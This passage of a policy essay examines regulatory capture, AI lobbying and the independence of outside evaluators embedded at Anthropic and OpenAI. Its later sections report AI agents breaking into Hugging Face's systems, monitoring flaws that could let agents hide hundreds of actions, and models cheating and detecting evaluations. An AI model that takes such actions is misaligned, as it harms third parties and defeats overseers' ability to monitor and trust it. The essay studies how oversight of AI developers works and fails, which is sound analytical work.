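Fox had earlier described reform in Mexico as a sandwich, with officials at the top and organized citizens at the bottom putting pressure on whoever resists in between. Sympathetic officials can protect citizens from reprisals and punish the people those citizens expose. Citizens, in turn, can supply evidence that officials would struggle to collect and make dropping a case politically damaging.

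Lagunes (2017) draws on Fox's work to distinguish making officials explain themselves from making them face consequences, and argues that requiring explanations works only if officials also risk consequences. For his research in Peru, he told mayors that civil society groups were watching particular public works with the support of the national anti-corruption agency. This seems to have lowered the projects' costs, according to Keefer and Roseth. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, a study from Uganda, suggests that citizen monitoring often fails because the information never reaches anyone senior enough to punish the people responsible.

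Fox's argument fits the evidence better than the idea that more tools are always better, because it explains what each side contributes. But it has two weaknesses as a guide to capture. First, researchers can rarely test a strategic campaign in a randomized trial, because it has many parts that change. Tactical projects are much easier to test, which could make the comparison unfair in either direction. Second, the strategy needs someone in the state who is both powerful and willing. Colombia had national prosecutors outside the firms' reach, but if an industry has also won over the national government, citizens may have nobody above the regulator to turn to.

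### When one person can disable every check

The calculation that three checks catch 66% of violations assumed that they fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several safeguards. In 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators, so the failure of any one should not have mattered, but the tsunami knocked out 12 of them.

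A minister can disable three overseers at once, as the tsunami disabled the generators. Suppose an inspector, an auditor and a prosecutor would each independently catch 30% of violations without interference, but all answer to a minister who blocks every check in a fifth of cases. Together they would catch 53% of violations, instead of the 66% they would catch if the minister never interfered. Adding more checks under the same minister could never raise the total above 80%.

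Even this is too optimistic about capture, because an industry, unlike a tsunami, chooses its targets. It will ask the minister for help with the cases that would cost it the most, so the blocked fifth could include most of the serious harm.

Checks can also fail together because they use the same information. If a regulator, an outside auditor and a journalist all rely on a factory's own emissions data, a false reading will probably fool all three. Even if they are legally independent of each other, together they are little better than one check at catching the error.

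Hungary shows that even many tools together can achieve little when they depend on one government. In the second half of 2022, the government made a long list of promises to the European Union, which was threatening to withhold money. *A year of missed opportunities* (2023), an assessment by the Hungarian anti-corruption group K-Monitor, describes them as the largest anti-corruption and rule-of-law package in ten years. They included a new Integrity Authority to protect EU money from fraud, but it relied on prosecutors and other state bodies to punish anyone.

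*Trials and Errors* (Martin and Hajnal, 2025), the study of 27 EU-prescribed measures mentioned earlier, found that they did not remove systemic corruption, meaning corruption that is part of how the state normally works. The EU had plenty of financial leverage. It froze about €18 billion, and Hungary had already lost more than €1 billion for failing to carry out anti-corruption reforms, according to the legal website Just Security.

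If 27 independent measures each had a 10% chance of exposing a corrupt scheme, at least one would expose it 94% of the time. The Hungarian measures were not independent, because the government had to carry them out, and people close to it had the most to lose if they worked. Common-cause failure is therefore a plausible explanation, but Martin and Hajnal's study doesn't prove it, because it covered one country over a short period, and some of the measures may have needed more time or simply been weak.

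The EU's demand in Ukraine was easier to check because it wanted one law repealed. A government can more easily appear to comply with 27 administrative reforms while making sure none of them threatens it.

### The case against more layers

Every check takes time and money, including from people who have done nothing wrong. In *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti used US federal contracts from 2005 to 2015 to compare bureaucratic checks by government contracting offices with oversight of some contractors by private insurers, who had their own money at stake. The bureaucratic checks made outcomes worse. An extra layer of oversight can therefore do harm even when nobody is trying to get around it.

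Layered safeguards can also turn into box-ticking. Organizations sometimes adopt ethics codes because respectable organizations are expected to have them, which researchers at GI ACE, an anti-corruption research program, call mimicry. U4's *The effectiveness of integrity-led anti-corruption interventions* cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort's conclusion that corporate compliance programs are at best meant to avoid heavy fines and at worst cosmetic. A regulated firm may prefer ten weak safeguards to one strong one, because it can point to the list whenever someone proposes a stricter rule.

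Checkers may also work less hard when they know someone else is checking. If each of the three people in the first example relaxes and catches only 11% of violations instead of 30%, together they catch slightly less than one careful person would alone. When something goes wrong, each can blame the others, so *q* may fall as well. I don't know of good evidence on how often this happens in regulation, but the risk is a reason to give each overseer a specific task that nobody else is responsible for.

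Finally, one reasonable anti-corruption tool can undermine another. Chile's audits unintentionally pushed officials away from competitive auctions. Gerardino and colleagues found that contracts then went more often to firms that had already been selling to the same public body. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that prices rose substantially for the few products they could compare.

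Rewards and punishments can also conflict. In an experiment by Armantier and Boly, graders could take a bribe to give an exam paper a better mark. A pay scheme that combined bonuses with penalties tended to make them more willing to take it. The Campbell review attributes this to the scheme turning the graders' attention from their duty to the money. Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen did not find that punishment crowded out ethics in Poland, though they did not design their study to test this.

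### Does layering work against capture?

There is reasonable evidence that combinations of tools work better than single tools against bribery and embezzlement, though most of it comes from games. None of these studies tests whether the same is true for capture by lawful influence. The Colombian case comes closest because the firms were few and well connected, but they were breaking their contracts, so a prosecutor had grounds to charge them. When a favor is legal, more audits and publicity may expose it, but they don't lead to a penalty.

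Even for ordinary corruption, the evidence is stronger for pairing a tool with another that supplies what it lacks than for adding a backup. Higher fines made detection worthwhile, performance data made meetings worthwhile, and the threat of prosecution gave force to the students' visits. Hardly any of the studies tested whether a second overseer catches what the first one misses, which is what people usually mean when they recommend layering tools against capture.

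Backup overseers should still help in principle, because an industry that wins over one then has to win over another. How much they help depends on how separate they are. If an inspector and an auditor have the same minister, budget and company data, an industry can target both at once. It would have to approach a court, a foreign lender and a newspaper with its own sources separately, and would probably find some of them much harder to influence than others.

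Few studies have compared the tools at equal cost either. In experiments, two tools together usually cost more than one, so the combination might do better only because of the extra money. A regulator could test this by randomly assigning factories to three groups. The first would get twice the usual number of audits. The second would get the usual number plus a reporting line for employees, run by a body that does not answer to the regulator, at the same total cost as the first. The third would stay as it was. A separate team would then take unannounced measurements to see which group polluted least.

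## Is AI policy being captured, and by whom?

Nobody has run an experiment like that on AI developers, and most rules for them are too new for researchers to compare their results. Research so far mostly describes how companies try to influence AI policy, and there is much less evidence on whether they succeed.

### What experts thought in early 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. Most worked in the United States, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

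| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Prestige that makes policymakers defer to executives and engineers | 7 |
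| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favors | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak or no regulation than about rules that shut out competitors, which came up in only three interviews.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, which may differ from how well it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. Some findings quickly became outdated. No government in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could not have seen lenient enforcement, and AI companies and their investors had not yet spent heavily on elections. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. If they can't agree on what regulation is for, it will often be hard to say when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

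### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in news coverage. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms, from bribery and lobbying to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of four policy events: AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

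Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how common lobbying is, because people who study capture tend to save articles about it, and Reuters can't report private meetings it doesn't know about.

Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The total of 249 therefore depends heavily on judgment. It also depends on a very broad idea of capture, since two of the most common mechanisms were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Breaking copyright law is capture only if the company's influence is the reason it goes unpunished.

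Even perfect coding could not show that influence changed an outcome. Suppose an article reports that a company called a draft rule "red tape" and that the government later delayed the rule. The complaint might have caused the delay, but so might an election or a mistake in the draft. To find out, researchers would need evidence, such as earlier drafts or officials' notes, of what the government would have done without the complaint. A complaint that the government ignored could also count as an instance. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results can't establish causation. The study is more useful as a record of the arguments companies and officials make. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

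### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that an industry will overwhelm an agency with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested part of this theory on AI. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

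Businesses cited less evidence than any other kind of organization. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited far more laws and government documents than individual businesses did, so some companies may leave that work to their associations.

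Commenters of all kinds cited their own organization's work. Thirty-eight of them made 55% of these citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. If a few organizations are narrowing the evidence that regulators see, not all of them are companies.

These results are evidence against one form of information capture, but they do not rule out others. Tran and colleagues counted sources without testing their quality or whether regulators used them, and the business category was not limited to AI developers. A developer may also know unpublished facts about its models and assert them without citing a source. Much of the influence may also come through informal contacts, which industry dominated before the EPA proposed its air pollution rules, and companies with that access have less need to cite sources in public comments.

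### Are developers weakening the rules?

One accusation is that AI developers use lobbying, campaign money and their control of expertise to weaken or delay regulation. They are spending more. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that six AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

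Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) describes these as record quarters for all three, though Nvidia uses a different accounting method. In Brussels, Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with EU officials than any single European company, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

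High spending on lobbying isn't evidence of success, since companies may well lobby hardest when they are losing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* connects the latest rise with bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of tougher rules.

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First supports stricter rules, and its political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times'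 *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that some of Public First's other donors are anonymous, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic stress their independence from the groups.

After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. By comparison, Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the election, and the crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports an earlier CNBC count, in which about three-quarters of the AI groups' spending on federal candidates had gone to primaries.

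The effect of this spending is hard to judge. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Still, opponents of regulation need less from their allies than supporters of regulation do, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

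To show that companies had weakened a rule, researchers would need drafts from before and after the companies intervened, and evidence that officials had no good reason of their own for the change. They could also compare the votes of lawmakers who received campaign help with those of similar lawmakers who did not. They could start with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues cite a report that its drafters, working with industry, weakened it at every stage until its human rights protections were optional. This is consistent with companies having weakened the code, but isn't enough to establish who caused the changes.

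The same difficulty arises in Washington. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Some of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared that self-regulation would replace law. But President Trump had already dismissed calls for stronger safeguards, so he might have preferred a voluntary deal even without lobbying.

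### Are the leading developers shutting out rivals?

The opposite accusation is that the leading developers want regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. This is a version of Stigler's argument about control over entry. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $20 million. That adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it triples the cost of a $10 million one. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, also couldn't fully comply with a law that required them to monitor how people use a released model or to withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

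David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now helps lead the president's science and technology council, has made this accusation repeatedly. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. In August 2026 he compared a proposed body that would test models before release to the DMV, the office where American drivers wait in line for licenses.

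The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea, according to the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that they were so far ahead of everyone else that they didn't need anyone's permission. He said they did not need the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or to set up an approval process, and they did not need outside evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. He thought customers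 and the risk of lawsuits already gave both companies good reason to make their models safe. If they refused to slow down without the regulations they wanted, he would take their call for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture.

A reasonable answer to Sacks is that each company may be willing to slow down only if the other does, because otherwise it would lose ground to a rival that might be less careful. If two competitors agree to hold back their products, they may be breaking antitrust law. Sacks accepts similar reasoning about countries when he warns, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for prevention, since they usually come after someone has been hurt.

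But a cartel would also ask for an agreement between the two leaders to slow down, with evaluators checking everyone behind them. Amodei may sincerely believe the dangers are real, as he told CBS News, and still propose something that shuts out his rivals.

Whether a rule would keep out competitors therefore depends largely on which models it covers. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would have little effect on competition, because training such a model is already enormously expensive. One expert told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The accusation would be far more plausible if the rule also covered much weaker models. Another expert doubted that developers were trying to shut out rivals, because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic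 and OpenAI were preparing to go public by mid-2026.

If a leading developer opposed exemptions for smaller firms, or rejected a cheaper rule that protected the public equally well, that would be good evidence for the accusation. Support for such exemptions would be evidence against it. A bill that a company drafts, as Anthropic did in 2026, is a better guide to what the company wants than its chief executive's essays. Sacks's motives deserve scrutiny too, since he co-founded an investment firm. Wei and colleagues note that some corporate accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's interests.

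Both accusations could be true at once. A former congressional staffer suggested in the 2024 interviews that a large company might want the law to require exactly what it already does. The company would avoid stricter rules, and its competitors would have to pay to catch up.

Neither accusation yet meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. There is strong evidence that companies try to prevent or weaken regulation, but few studies show that a particular rule would have been stricter without those efforts. The evidence for the second accusation is weaker, because a company that feared its own technology would also ask for regulation.

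### Why regulators need the companies

A regulator that refused to talk to AI developers would probably write bad rules. For example, it might require 90 days of testing before any change to a model as a precaution, which would also stop a developer from quickly fixing a dangerous flaw. An engineer at any of the companies could point this out. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable for this reason. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which former EPA regulators said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

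Useful information from industry often comes mixed with self-interest. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange gave helpful information along with points that suited the company. Another expert thought that extra technical staff in Congress, some of whom industry pays for, made extreme regulation less likely. Those staff may recognize unworkable ideas, or they may have absorbed the industry's outlook. A government can't tell which without experts of its own. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend building technical expertise in government and giving academics funding and computing power that don't come from the companies.

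### How AI differs from other regulated industries

Defense and nuclear power also involve secrecy, scarce expertise and close ties to government. AI combines these problems with very rapid change and very few leading companies. Sacks counts only two at the frontier. The study that found favoritism among patent examiners used about a million applications, but no statistical test could detect favoritism among two companies. Officials who deal with the same few firms every week may also come to share their outlook, and they have few other potential employers in the field.

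Those firms have much of the expertise and computing power. A pollution regulator can ask a university chemist to check a factory's samples, but academics who study the largest AI models often depend on companies for computing power. At an AI ethics conference, one of the experts in the 2024 study asked a small group of critics of corporate influence whether they had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, and a large share had. Sacks similarly complains that METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff.

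Secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside an AI company to notice a problem. Neighbors may see smoke from a factory, but the public can't see an unreleased model that a company is using internally. Even Sacks, a presidential adviser, told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

AI also changes faster than the evidence about it. In the public comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 42% of research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed. If a regulator waits for better evidence, that evidence may be about a model nobody uses any more. Meanwhile, the developer is likely to have the best information about the newer model.

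The government is a customer as well. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called it a "gigantic potential customer" and a public validator of new technology. A department that relies on a company's model may not want another part of the government to restrict it.

The government can also misuse its power over developers. In June 2026 it stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Kommersant's *FT* (2026) adds that the government later lifted the restrictions, that the White House reportedly asked OpenAI to delay another model, and that officials reportedly discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. There may have been good security reasons to delay both models. But a president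 could use the same power to punish a company for criticism, or to help one that the government partly owned. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't prevent this by limiting the president's power to remove an AI regulator's commissioners. If the government kept the test results secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a ban was political or necessary.

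## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI developers?

If neither the developer nor the government will reliably publish bad test results, someone else has to look inside the company. A handful of nonprofits and firms now do this as outside evaluators, testing a developer's models or safety practices without being part of the company. Until recently, most worked from outside the companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some of them desks in their offices, on terms each company negotiated separately.

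### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

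Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover, according to a company statement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). No other evaluator has this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

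Redactions kept readers from checking the reasoning in an assessment that METR began before the embedded program and published in November. METR spent about 11 weeks analyzing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not free to discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing.

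Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks. That may well be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would argue the same.

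METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated how much development was speeding up. These disagreements are decent evidence that METR doesn't just tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. A finding that delayed an important product would be stronger evidence, but METR has not yet published one.

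### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

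Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about such models. The public could therefore learn that an old model is safe without learning of Transluce's worries about a newer one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

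Apollo has a team of six evaluating OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish a fact it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news about a manager might reasonably keep quiet. Two people whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according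 to a CNBC article reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

In September, Sam Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting without being forced to, but has not kept Altman's promise.

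The terms are at least better than those OpenAI offered in the summer. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

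### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

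METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so OpenAI had no fee to withhold. But the investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They conceded in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators were short of time, much as Gujarat's auditors had been short of money, and OpenAI controlled how long the investigators spent on site.

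### How the terms compare with Gujarat's

The table sets the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful beside the two evaluator agreements whose terms are clearest.

| Question | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | A central pool | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
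| Who rechecks the work? | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | No recheck announced | No recheck announced |
| What rewards accuracy? | Higher pay for accurate readings | Reputation | Reputation |
| Who can end access? | Factories had to accept the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI; the pilot lasts six weeks |
| Who must act on a bad finding? | A regulator that could close factories | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI; a board committee gets the full report |

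The two agreements come closest to Gujarat on payment, but access can influence a nonprofit much as fees influence a private auditor. An evaluator that no developer will give access to has little to report, and its donors may lose interest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work if its first report annoys OpenAI. SE Gyges goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

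Publicity gives METR some protection. Dario Amodei named METR as an example when he promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, so expelling METR would be embarrassing. OpenAI could more easily let a six-week pilot lapse unnoticed.

The lack of rechecks is probably the most neglected problem. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported their findings from the summer pilot. Apollo and METR will both study alignment at OpenAI, and their findings might overlap enough for readers to compare them. If they don't, a second team would need the same unredacted evidence to tell whether the first had missed something.

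It would also be harder to pay evaluators for accuracy than it was in Gujarat, because a model may behave well when it detects a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to detect evaluations (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). An honest evaluator could therefore wrongly report that a model is safe, and a second honest evaluator could make the same mistake.

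### The dispute over money and friends

METR describes itself as funded by donations. It refuses money from the AI companies it evaluates and from their employees, but AI companies give it free access to their models for testing. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Some of its other funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk.

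In September the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends indirectly on Anthropic's success. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Bass alleged that Moskovitz's shares help fund two philanthropic organizations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without verifying it. The article cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a nonprofit, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

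Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organization. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, though it lists private investments only in broad categories. Even if Bass is right about where the money came from, he would need to show that a donor had influenced METR's findings or would stop giving if METR criticized Anthropic. METR's November reports make both less likely. The allegation is still a good reason for evaluators to publish their donors' stakes in the companies they evaluate, since a foundation with billions of dollars in one developer has more to give away if that developer does well.

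The personal ties are better documented, because METR disclosed many of them itself. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would have to stop assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

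METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't make evaluators stricter with their friends. Still, a rule against hiring anyone who had worked at a leading developer would exclude many of the people able to do the work. The evidence on patent examiners suggests that evaluators' future jobs deserve more attention than their past ones. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

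Anthropic also pays an evaluator directly. In September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. Yet Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need includes financial independence from the company they evaluate. Ana-Maria Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have a reason besides its fee to stay on good terms with developers.

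Accenture's size could still be useful. Its $1 billion would average $200 million a year, while METR's recent fundraising comes to about $142 million a year. The nonprofits have so far worked on a very small scale. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. There are probably more to find, but the companies most able to pay for a larger evaluation sector are the ones it is supposed to check.

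### A central fund

The remedy closest to Gujarat's would require every leading developer to contribute to a fund. The body running the fund would assign evaluators and pay them a flat fee, so developers could not choose a lenient one. It could also pay a second team to repeat part of the work.

The Gujarat experiment had enough audit firms for random assignment to be effective. Very few organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models, and a developer may have legitimate security reasons to object to some of their staff. Suppose four evaluators qualify and one is lenient. A lottery picks the lenient one 25% of the time. If the developer can reject two of the others on security grounds, that rises to 50%, and if it can reject all three, to 100%. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to rule on objections. The industry could also try to influence who runs the fund or which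 evaluators qualify, and a single success could affect every assignment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers to leave more to the companies. In its account of third-party assessments, the forum writes that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer can often judge better than a central office when a test would be informative, but it could also use that knowledge to avoid tests at inconvenient times.

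### Regulatory markets

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition should encourage the regulators to find cheaper and better methods than a government agency would, and the government could revoke the license of any that failed to achieve the results.

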